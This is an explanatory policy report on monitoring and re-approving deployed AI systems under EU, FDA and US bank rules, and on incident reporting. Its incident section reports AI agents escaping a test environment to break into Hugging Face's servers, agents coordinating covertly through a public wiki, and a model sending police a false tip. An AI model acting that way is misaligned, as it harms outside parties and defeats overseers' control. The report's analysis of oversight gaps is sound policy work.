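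*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article on what experts can verify in public procurement checklists, warns that tracking many measures produces more false alarms. If a provider tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, at least one alarm will sound in about 64% of months even if nothing is wrong. Checking a single measure every month has a similar effect, with a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

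A provider can exploit the same arithmetic by tracking 20 measures and reporting only the three that look best. The simplest protection is to agree on the measures and thresholds before the results come in. Some statistical tests also remain valid however often someone looks at the data, and an overseer can ask whether the provider uses one.

### When the average stays the same

Suppose the council rechecks 2,000 decisions, of which 1,800 concern employees and 200 concern self-employed people.

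| | Employees | Self-employed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions rechecked | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Errors at approval | 90 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Errors now | 72 (4%) | 28 (14%) | 100 (5%) |

The error rate for self-employed people has nearly tripled, a rise of 5.8 standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. A report that gave only the overall rate would show no change, because a small improvement for the larger group has cancelled out the rise.

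The overseer has to ask for these results before knowing which group has the problem. Groups protected by discrimination law are an obvious place to start, but the important difference may be the region, the type of claim or the equipment used. In London, it was probably in part the scanner model. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* also recommends separating easy cases from hard ones, because a system can fail most of the hard ones and still have a good average.

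Dividing the results into more groups creates more chances of a false alarm and leaves fewer cases in each group. If the sample included only 20 self-employed people, a rise from 5% to 14% would mean about three errors instead of one. The council could conclude little from that rise, but it could combine several months of results or read the individual files.

### Which updates should a provider announce?

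Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After a hospital network upgrades the software in its scanners, the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system starts to recommend transfers more often for some patients over 75. The doctors had learned when to trust the old version, and nobody tells them that the system now behaves differently.

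Under their proposal, the provider lists the measurements that matter for safe use and records their values when the system enters service. It measures them again after every update. A serious decline triggers reassessment or a return to the old version. The disclosure rule covers smaller changes, which leave the system acceptable but might still mislead its users:

If Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε, disclose the update.

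Here m₀ is the original set of measurements, mᵢ is the set after update i, Δ is the distance between them and ε is the threshold. The simplest way to calculate Δ is to add up the size of each measurement's change, whether it rose or fell.

Suppose the stroke system is originally right for 94% of all patients and 92% of those over 75, and recommends transferring 20% of patients. After an update, these figures are 95%, 88% and 26%. The differences are 1, 4 and 6 points, which add up to a distance of 11 points. If the threshold is 5 points, the provider must announce the update even though overall accuracy has improved.

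The rule compares every version with the original, which prevents small changes from building up unnoticed. If each update moved one measurement by 2 points in the same direction, no update would cross the 5-point threshold when compared with the previous version, but the third would cross it when compared with the original, because the total change would be 6 points.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the list of measurements. If the provider had tracked only overall accuracy, the distance would have been 1 point and the doctors would have been told nothing about patients over 75. An overseer should therefore see the list and the threshold before the first update. Adding up the differences also gives improvements and declines equal weight, although Ferrario and Hatherley would let a provider weight declines more heavily.

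Ferrario and Hatherley would tailor the notice of an update to its reader. A doctor would see a short on-screen banner stating which recommendations may differ and for whom, a manager would get a summary, and an auditor would get the full test results. Recipients would confirm receipt. This record would matter if a doctor unaware of an update relied on the system a few days later and a patient deteriorated. Without it, the provider could show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital that it had trained its staff at the start, but neither could show that the doctor knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future research to test whether such notices help doctors use the system well.

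### How good are the monitoring methods?

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories:

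| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it meets laws, standards and guidelines |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people |

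An overseer can use the categories to spot what a report leaves out. A monthly report on response times and outages covers only operations, but a system can run without interruption while giving more and more wrong answers.

Rao and colleagues found that best practices, validated methods and even a shared vocabulary are still "nascent". Workshop participants were unsure how to set baselines, how to tell when a model had become outdated, and what to do after an alarm. Officials who find these questions hard are in much the same position as the specialists. Their report gathers opinions and published work but didn't test any monitoring method, so it can't show how often monitoring fails.

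Naveed and colleagues looked for such tests in a November 2026 review of 94 sources (37 academic publications and 57 others, including preprints and vendors' websites). Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled settings, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. Two of the 94 sources included monitoring for concept drift, the kind of change that comparing inputs and outputs can miss entirely.

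Most of the 45 unevaluated sources were non-academic, mainly vendors' websites, where one wouldn't expect a careful experiment. Some of these tools may work well, but a buyer can't tell which. Vendors often cite their number of customers instead of an evaluation, and one claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product. An overseer should ask how many known faults the tool caught, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

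The review also finds that monitoring is better at detecting problems than at explaining them. Finding the cause of a fault was the most commonly reported difficulty, and none of the 94 sources reported monitoring a whole system, from incoming data to the effects on users. A provider may therefore know that something has changed but need a long manual investigation to find out why. An overseer can ask in advance which parts of the system nobody monitors.

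### Does a checklist only produce paperwork?

A provider can supply every document on the list and still run a bad system. It can write a monitoring plan that nobody follows, name an officer who has no power, and set thresholds too high to trigger an alarm. At the NIST workshops, one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people are under pressure to meet it.

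*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* takes the objection seriously, because the article itself blames accumulated procedure for slowing American government. Its example is the revision of one number in an air-quality standard, which took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. The article replies that an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not grow as fast as the number or complexity of the decisions. It acknowledges that this argument fails if the cost of audits rises in proportion to the complexity of the models, in which case the dossier will become another layer of bureaucracy.

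That reasonably answers the complaint about cost, but it doesn't deal with honesty. The same article accepts that courts can confirm that an agency has produced its documents, but not that they are accurate. It still proposes that courts presume the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency completed the dossier and obtained independent verification. This would give agencies a strong incentive to produce good documents, whether or not the system was good.

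Paperwork has limits even when it is completed honestly. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two checklists for public bodies, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and assumes that qualified experts apply them. Even these experts can't yet verify some of the items, so a completed box for one of those items shows only that somebody considered it. For example, experts can measure how often people disagreed when labelling a set of traffic images, but they can't yet determine what that disagreement implies for the safety of a car trained on them.

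Other requests are hard to satisfy with documents alone, because somebody has to operate the system or show how they responded to a real warning:

- **Run these 50 cases through both the approved version and today's version.** The inspector chooses the cases. If the provider has lost the old version, or the answers differ in ways that the change log can't explain, its records are inadequate.
- **Show us what happened after the last alarm.** The provider should be able to name who received it, what they did and how long they took. If there has been no alarm in two years, the thresholds may be too loose.
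- **Put a fault into a copy of the data and see whether the monitor notices.** Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors with past incidents or deliberate faults before relying on them.
- **Let us pick 100 decisions at random and have someone else recheck them.** This tests the provider's error rate without relying on its own choice of cases.
- **Turn the system off for a morning.** Staff will soon discover whether the switch works and whether they can still do the job. Where this would be dangerous, as in an emergency department, they can practise the manual procedure on past cases.

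A layperson can make all of these requests and understand most of the results, although they may need a technical adviser to choose a realistic fault. A provider could rehearse for an inspection, so the inspector should choose the cases and the date and announce them as late as possible.

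## When does a changed system need fresh approval?

If an inspector finds that a system now answers some cases differently from the approved version, somebody has to decide whether the old approval still covers it. Providers would put off fixing faults if every change needed a new approval, but if no change did, the approval might soon be for a version that is no longer in use.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a significant change that the provider did not plan for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get future changes approved together with the device. American bank supervisors don't approve most models. They expect each bank to keep testing its own, and they examine how well it does so.

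### The EU test: "substantial modification"

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring or hiring. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.

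Providers often assess their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that most Annex III systems, including credit and hiring tools, go through "internal control", which involves no outside body. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, sometimes need an outside assessor. Medical devices follow the procedure in device law. For riskier devices, this involves a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have authorised to certify products.

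A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer simply goes on using it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report from a series that Apple, Microsoft and other member companies supported, sets out the definition. A change made after the system enters the market or service is substantial if both of these are true:

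- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that calls for fresh approval. Its wording is slightly broader than the Act's definition, since it covers a change that "may affect" compliance. A provider unsure what an update has done could therefore reach different answers from the two texts, of which only the definition is binding.

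CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to product law, under which a manufacturer reassessing a changed product can reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the tool to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider, with a provider's duties.

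Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model the tool is built on. CERRE leaves these cases open, and in June 2026 it was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development, so a provider has no official standard for checking whether retraining has affected its compliance on accuracy.

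### Planning a change to avoid reassessment

When a system keeps learning in use, Article 43 of the EU AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider specified and documented them at the first one. The Act's definition of "substantial modification" also excludes any change the provider planned, so scheduled retraining of a model that does not learn in use can be exempt too. CERRE adds that the results must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

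This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A notified body can object if a medical device's plan is too vague, but for a credit model, a single firm can write the plan, accept it, and decide whether each update fits it.

The test also works poorly for general-purpose assistants, because it compares a changed system with a previously assessed version, and most assistants have never been assessed. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has altered the underlying model. CERRE considers it unclear whether the company also becomes one if its personnel staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs.

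A company that becomes a provider in this way needs information from the chatbot's maker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so many providers could probably avoid it with a sentence in their terms of use.

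### When the EU rules start

The amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, but many guides still give the original starting date of 2 August 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
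| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, including older ones |

A system already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect has to follow them only if someone later makes "significant changes" to its design. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. A private lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, but if it improves the model, it may have to comply with all of them.

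### The duty to keep watching

The Act also requires post-market monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, in the text consolidated at 27 July 2026, a provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still meets the requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces and other law-enforcement deployers.

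The provider must put its monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Device makers and banks can add the required elements to plans they already keep under other EU laws, if this protects people equally well. The original Act would have let the Commission impose a binding template, but in 2026 legislators replaced it with a voluntary one so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisations. Inspectors may therefore find it harder to compare providers' plans.

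A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*). Separate deadlines apply to reporting serious incidents.

### The FDA: approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan is a part of a device application in which the maker describes changes it intends to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), though some guides still cite the December 2024 version.

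Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises what the plan has to cover. Suppose a company sells a tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs taken on phones. Its plan would have three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model twice a year on pictures from new phones. "Improving the model" would be too vague for anyone to review.
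- **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will gather the pictures, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets the pass marks. For example, a new version might have to catch at least 90% of cancers in every age group, using test pictures that played no part in training.
- **Impact assessment.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks. Pictures from new phones might improve results for most patients and worsen them for people who still have old ones.

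According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a company can include a plan with an application by any of the three main routes to the American market. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. If the skin-cancer company wanted its tool to diagnose eczema as well, a plan for retraining on new phones would not cover that change.

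The guidance describes what the FDA would like to see in an application, but it creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, quoting the agency.

This improves on self-assessment in the EU because an outside regulator examines the plan before the company can use it. However, the FDA has to judge the tests before anyone knows their results, and a weak pass mark may look reasonable until an update meets it and harms patients. There is little public evidence on how many makers use these plans or how often a planned change goes wrong, so it is too early to say whether they make devices safer or mainly save companies time.

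### Banks: testing that doesn't wait for a change

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two American bank regulators, issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, became the standard account of how a bank should test its models. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017.

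The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people who had not built a model should examine it critically, with enough expertise to find its faults and enough authority to get them fixed. These validators would check whether the model's design suited its purpose, whether it kept working as conditions changed, and whether its predictions matched what later happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, even if no one had changed it.

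A supervisor can examine this work without rebuilding the model. Suppose a bank's model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default, and 7% did. The supervisor can ask for the validators' report and see whether they noticed the difference, whom they told and what the bank did next. If the bank kept using the model, the supervisor can ask who accepted the risk and why. The supervisor can also pick another model from the bank's inventory and ask for the same records.

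This approach can fail if the validators share a mistaken assumption with the developers, such as that house prices won't fall everywhere at once. Their report may then be thorough and still wrong. An examiner who compares several banks' forecasts for similar loans has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7, so anyone who still cites SR 11-7 as current is out of date. The new guidance keeps the main subjects, including validation, monitoring and the checking of predictions against outcomes. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, describes several limits:

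- It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that.
- The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It excludes generative and agentic AI, meaning models that produce text or other content and systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

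The 2011 document was also guidance, but banks relied on it heavily, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners can still criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. To criticise a bank for skipping validation, an examiner must now show why that was unsafe or unlawful.

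The regulators exclude generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". That is an understandable reason not to write detailed rules, but the exclusion leaves out some of the models that change fastest. In April the regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.

### One retrained model under all three systems

Suppose a provider uses recent cases to retrain the skin-cancer tool, or a credit model that predicts who will repay a loan. The provider tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 cases.

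| | People under 30 | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Old version right | 900 (90%) | 8,100 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| New version right | 820 (82%) | 8,370 (93%) | 9,190 (91.9%) |

The new version makes 190 fewer errors overall but 80 more among people under 30. Whether it needs fresh approval depends on where the provider is and what changes it planned.

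| | Who reviews the new version? | Is new approval needed? | Who must hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, retraining not planned | The provider, and for many medical devices a notified body | Probably | Deployers, if the system no longer complies |
| EU, retraining planned | The provider | No, if results stay within the assessed limits | Possibly nobody who relies on the system |
| FDA, plan with a 90% pass mark for each age group | The maker, using the authorised protocol | The update fails, so the maker must fix it or seek approval separately | The FDA, if the maker applies |
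| FDA, plan with an overall pass mark only | The maker, using the authorised protocol | No | Users, as far as the labelling rules require |
| US bank guidance | The bank's validators, and perhaps an examiner later | No | The bank's own managers |

The EU answer is only "probably" because the Act has no figure that settles the matter. CERRE gives retraining that changes accuracy across groups as an example of a change that can affect compliance, but it treats routine retraining that shifts results "slightly" as unclear. Here the error rate for people under 30 has risen from 10% to 18%, which is hard to call slight.

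For the credit model, new approval may also be a weaker check than it seems, because the provider decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, assesses the new version itself. A public authority can disagree later, but only if it finds out about the change.

A model's users may never hear of a change that is not substantial. Many changes that matter to them, including shifts in performance between groups, require no new EU assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley designed their disclosure rule to cover these changes.

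Under the FDA's process, the agency makes the important decision before the retraining, when it reviews the plan's pass marks. An official reading the plan can ask whether an update could pass every test and still make the system worse for some group of patients. If so, the time to object is before the agency authorises the plan.

At an American bank, the validators should find the problem if they separate the results by age. The guidance does not require the bank to get approval for the new version, but an examiner has firmer grounds to intervene if lending law forbids the way it treats younger applicants.

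### What if nobody changes the model?

Now suppose accuracy for people under 30 falls from 90% to 82% even though the provider has changed nothing. New phones may process photographs differently, or young borrowers may have started earning money in ways that are rare in the old records. As many people get wrong answers as if the provider's own change had caused the drop, but the legal position is different.

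Under the EU definition, a substantial modification is a change to the AI system, so a change in the cases the system receives doesn't count, however much damage it does. An FDA change control plan doesn't cover such a change either, because it is for changes the maker intends to make. Only the banking approach, which has the least legal force of the three, treats both kinds of change alike, because validators compare predictions with outcomes whatever caused the error.

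An update to X-ray software tripled one breast-screening system's recall rate, but the model had not changed, so its provider had no modification to report.

CERRE describes a more complicated version, in which a hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to warn ward staff when a patient is deteriorating. A fourth uses those warnings to help allocate beds. The first company then releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system's warnings may become less reliable, because it sets its alarms using those scores and its maker tested it with the old ones. This could happen even if each company followed its own plan correctly.

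On paper, the monitoring duties in the current rules largely cover these cases. Article 72 requires monitoring throughout a system's life, including its interactions with other systems, and a provider that finds a breach must act immediately. Medical device law has a similar aim. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a duty on developers to provide evidence that a device performs as intended for its entire lifecycle. A provider can therefore break the law by letting a model deteriorate, even if it never updates the model.

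In practice, monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval. A provider knows when it is about to release an update and can test it first, but it usually discovers drift only after people have received wrong answers, and it may depend on deployers for the evidence. For a credit model, that evidence can take years to arrive, and faster proxy measures can miss concept drift. Article 72 sets no level of performance at which the provider must act, so the provider has to decide for itself whether an ageing model still complies, and it has a financial reason to conclude that it does.

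The rules can discourage repairs. To correct drift, a provider usually has to retrain the model or move its threshold. If it didn't plan for this, the repair may require a new conformity assessment, while leaving the model alone requires none. The provider can avoid this problem with a change control plan, which gets the repair approved in advance. For example, a breast-screening company could get approval to reset its threshold whenever a hospital updates its X-ray software. However, these plans help only with changes in the world that somebody foresaw.

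The reply fails almost completely for systems that were on the EU market before their high-risk rules started. Unless someone significantly redesigns these systems, neither Article 72 nor the duty of reassessment applies to them. Manufacturers of medical devices still have monitoring duties under medical device legislation, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company's old hiring tool may have no equivalent deadline, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

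Legislators could close much of the gap by making review depend on results. An approval would state the lowest acceptable accuracy for each important group, and a fall below that level would trigger a review, whether the cause was an update, a new scanner or a recession. Providers already set such pass marks for planned updates, so they could apply the same marks to regular samples of live cases. This would cause some false alarms, especially for small groups, and a provider might have to answer for changes it could not have prevented. But a review need not imply blame, and a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whether or not the model has changed.

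An expiry date would be simpler. The provider would have to show recent results every few years to keep its approval, which would catch slow drift but could miss a sudden change until the next renewal. The yearly reviews in the 2011 bank guidance were similar, but without the threat of losing approval. In 2025, however, the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

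## How do overseers learn that a system in use has gone wrong?

A rule that reopens an approval when results get worse works only if the overseer hears about those results. Sometimes the law requires the provider to report a failure. Otherwise the overseer depends on a complaint, an employee who speaks up, a journalist, an independent researcher or a public database of incidents. Each of these routes misses some failures, and most of the routes can miss slow harm spread over many people.

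### What providers must report

In the EU, the duty to report failures of high-risk systems comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. A provider must tell a national authority about any "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
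- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that New York adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

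| | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of people's legal protections, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

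The EU deadlines are maximums. A provider must report a death as soon as it suspects its system was the cause, and can send an incomplete report first. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a death linked to an AI scanner is reported under the older system for devices. In California, the 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable public safety agency, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

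Almost nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet, because the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. But developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*).

These deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, which may be long after it happens. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. It could have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, even though the police weren't told for at least two months. A short deadline achieves little if the developer isn't looking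 for failures, so an overseer should ask when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it and when it disclosed it.

### One breach under several definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible, as KQED reported. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

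The breach harmed Hugging Face, but no public account mentions a death or injury. Most of California's definition requires physical harm, and by that standard the breach was a near miss. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local.

Legislators had made that threshold harder to meet. Amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the law had covered any serious loss of control, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. The deception category still leaves some room for argument, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the laws in California, New York or Illinois, which has a similar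 statute.

OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that EU law required this report but may not require one for future incidents of the same kind. The same breach could therefore be reportable under EU law but not under California law.

The EU definition has its own gap. Hennis describes how OpenAI agents also used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. Nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed, so the episode probably falls outside the Act, although no regulator has ruled on it. The public learned of it from Reuters, which reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. A regulator might well have wanted to know that agents were coordinating on public websites, whether or not the wiki was damaged.

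US agencies have started to define such events more broadly. Hoefer describes October 2026 guidance from the standards agency NIST and two security agencies. Under this guidance, an AI agent causes a "control incident" if it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance gives companies channels for reporting both, but it is voluntary.

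### The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act

A federal bill, H.R. 9477, would make some near misses reportable by law. The House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* page still listed it as introduced, the first stage. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor. H.R. 9477 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

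The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department decide which developers and models it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report events such as a model evading human oversight or gaining unauthorised access to computer systems. They could face penalties of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues.

The near-miss clause applies only if a serious incident was reasonably likely and nothing but luck or somebody outside the company prevented it. If the developer's last working safeguard stopped the incident, the clause would not require a report. This spares the government many minor reports, but the government would not learn how often a developer had only one working safeguard left.

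The bill would also stop courts from admitting a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments from using it to regulate or punish that developer. Hoefer explains that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew, which helps prevent a repeat but also helps anyone suing the company. The protection might therefore produce more candid reports, but an injured person would have to prove the same facts with other evidence.

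### Complaints, whistleblowers and the press

People affected by a system can complain even if its provider has nothing to report. California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office can use its powers after a complaint about a system it supervises. But complaints, like appeals, come only from people who notice the harm. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that software ranked the applications.

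An employee may know about a fault that no customer can see. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers it protects. The final law covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a fault while doing other work may have to rely on weaker general protections. Whistleblowers also can't reveal a problem that nobody in the company has noticed.

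Journalists can publish what a company would rather keep quiet, as Reuters did with the wiki, but they tend to choose failures that make a good story. Public incident databases inherit this bias. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with up to 58 reports on a single incident. Typical entries included Tesla crashes and deepfake scams.

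The database's founders took inspiration from aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed findings, but news reports seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. The database also records public responses from the organisations involved, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had one. An official can use the database to check whether a similar system has failed elsewhere. If the search finds nothing, the official has learned very little, particularly about software that works out of public view.

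### How much do automated monitors catch?

Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The companies that run these services can monitor them constantly, and software can detect many faults fairly easily, such as a service that stops responding. A wrong medical prediction or benefits decision is usually harder to detect, because software can't identify the mistake until somebody supplies the right answer.

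The study could count only incidents that someone or something had detected, so monitors may catch less than 61.7% of all incidents. If people reported 383 incidents, monitors reported 617 and another 500 went unnoticed, the monitors would have caught about 41% of the total. An overseer should ask a provider how each known incident came to light. If customers found most of them, the provider's monitors are probably missing others.

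### The Epic sepsis model

Independent researchers can sometimes find a failure that has produced no incident report. Epic Systems, an American patient-record software company, built a model that estimated hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at telling patients with sepsis from those without it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

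In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified the patients who developed sepsis and compared these outcomes with the model's scores. The model's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well its scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

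| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score high enough for an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score too low for an alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

At that alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right. The alerts were most useful for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of them.

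Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The study covered only one hospital system, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. It also cannot show whether the model had deteriorated or had never worked well in Michigan. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures could have expected much better performance than the researchers found.

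In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training may well improve the results, but it also leaves hospitals with different versions, so a good result in one hospital is weaker evidence that the model works in another.

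The Michigan researchers could do this work because they had both the model's scores and the patients' records. An outsider with neither could not have repeated the study. The work was also slow, and the results appeared about 20 months after the last hospital stay in the study.

### Why slow, spread-out harm goes unreported

Incident reporting works best for events that somebody can recognise one at a time, such as a crash or a data leak. A doctor who sees a patient develop sepsis without an alert may reasonably think it was a difficult case, and cannot tell from that one patient that the model misses two thirds of sepsis cases.

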